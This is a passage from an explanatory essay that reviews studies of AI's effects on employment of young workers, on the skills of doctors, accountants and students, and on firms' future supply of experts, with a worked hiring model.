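Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for such an effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Customer service and software development were among the most exposed. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6% to 9%.

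A firm might hire fewer young people for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates. The economists therefore compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, since a general slump at the firm should affect both. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs still fell 13% relative to those in the least exposed. The estimate rose to 16% in a November 2025 revision of the paper. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mostly use it to support their own work.

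This comparison cannot rule out causes that affect only the exposed jobs, such as firms moving call centres abroad or having hired too many programmers during the pandemic. The decline also began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when few firms were using AI for much customer service work, so AI probably does not explain all of it.

Humlum and Vestergaard reached a different result for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations, including customer support. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time.

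The two results can both be true, because an average over all workers can stay the same while newcomers do worse, which is roughly what the American records show. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) also found that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. The Danish study also measured the effects of a tool that employees use, which can differ considerably from the effects of an AI agent that answers customers in their place. Its data ended in 2024, before most firms had such agents.

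### Whether experienced people lose their skill

Firms that keep people to handle the hard cases rely on those people to keep their skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts about whether they will. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. After the AI arrived, they used it on some days and not on others.

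The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after the change:

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less attentive and less motivated when they have to search alone.

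Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths with or without AI. Osmani also thought it surprising that such experienced doctors could lose skill within three months.

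The last row of the table gives some support to this criticism. Doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than before they had it, although most trials of such tools show an improvement. Their skills may have declined more than the AI could make up for, or busier clinics and different patients may have lowered detection in both groups.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months of inattention may not be a lasting loss of skill. A doctor who has become used to waiting for the AI's marks might recover within a week of switching them off. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then have everyone work without it and track how long any difference lasted. If using AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, earlier trials that compared their work with and without AI would have exaggerated how much it helps.

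There is less evidence from service firms. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that had for years used software to manage records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they no longer fully understood how to do the work. Nobody had noticed earlier because the software kept producing acceptable results. The study covers one firm and relies largely on interviews, but the automation had lasted years rather than three months.

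Support workers at the American software company, by contrast, kept some of their extra speed when their AI assistant failed. They had still read every customer's problem and chosen what to send while using the assistant, whereas the accountants' software did most of their work for them. A service worker who only approves refunds that an AI agent has already decided on is closer to the accountants.

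*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this difference matters for beginners too. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, an ordinary chatbot raised marks in maths practice by 48%, but in a later exam without it, its users did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Another version gave hints designed by teachers instead of simply giving the answer. It raised practice marks by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. A firm could train newcomers similarly by having the assistant ask what they think the problem is before it suggests a reply.

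### Where the next experts will come from

The upholsterer who can recognise a faulty seat by pressing on it probably learned this from hundreds of ordinary ones. If AI takes the ordinary cases and firms hire fewer juniors, fewer people will get that practice. In the long run, the number of experts at a firm depends on three things:

experts = juniors hired per year × share who become experts × years they stay as experts

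Suppose an insurer hires 20 claims handlers a year. One in ten becomes a specialist after four years, and specialists stay for ten years, so the insurer has 20 × 0.1 × 10 = 20 specialists. If it cuts hiring to 8 a year, it will eventually have 8 specialists.

For the first four years, nothing seems to change, because handlers the insurer hired earlier keep qualifying as specialists. After that, two specialists leave each year and an average of 0.8 replace them, so the number of specialists falls slowly for another ten years. If the insurer notices the problem in year nine, when it has 14 specialists left, new recruits will need four years to qualify.

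Whether 8 specialists are enough depends on how much of their work AI does. If it does 60%, 8 are enough. But AI tends to take the easiest cases first, and if it does only 20%, the insurer will need 16. The insurer could still reach 16 with 8 new handlers a year by training them deliberately, so that one in five becomes a specialist instead of one in ten. This training might include solving old cases or sitting in on difficult calls.

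There is evidence that technology can take practice away from learners. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), the sociologist Matthew Beane studied trainee surgeons in American hospitals. In traditional surgery, the senior surgeon needs a trainee's hands, so the trainee learns by helping. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon operate almost alone, and many trainees spent most of the operation watching. A minority became skilled anyway, often by practising on simulators for long hours or seeking out operations with little supervision.

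*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Enrique Ide, 2025) models an economy in which young workers learn unwritten skills by working alongside experts. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately but leaves the next generation less skilled. Ide roughly estimates that this could reduce annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. AI co-pilots in the model partly offset this loss by helping people who missed that early experience, but they can also give juniors less reason to acquire the skills.

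These results are based on assumptions, not measurements. The payroll studies count jobs, so they cannot show whether the young people still being hired learn more or less than earlier recruits did. Employment of older workers in exposed occupations was still growing in 2025, so any shortage of experts would come later. It may never come if AI can handle the difficult cases before today's specialists retire. A firm that stops training juniors is relying on this, and would not find out it was wrong for several years.

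A single firm may find it attractive to cut back on training juniors, even if that is bad for the industry. An insurer that spends four years training a specialist can lose them to a competitor that trained nobody and offers slightly higher pay. This was true before AI, but juniors used to offset part of the cost of their training by answering simple enquiries. If an AI agent now answers those enquiries for a few cents, the firm has to pay for the training without getting that work in return.
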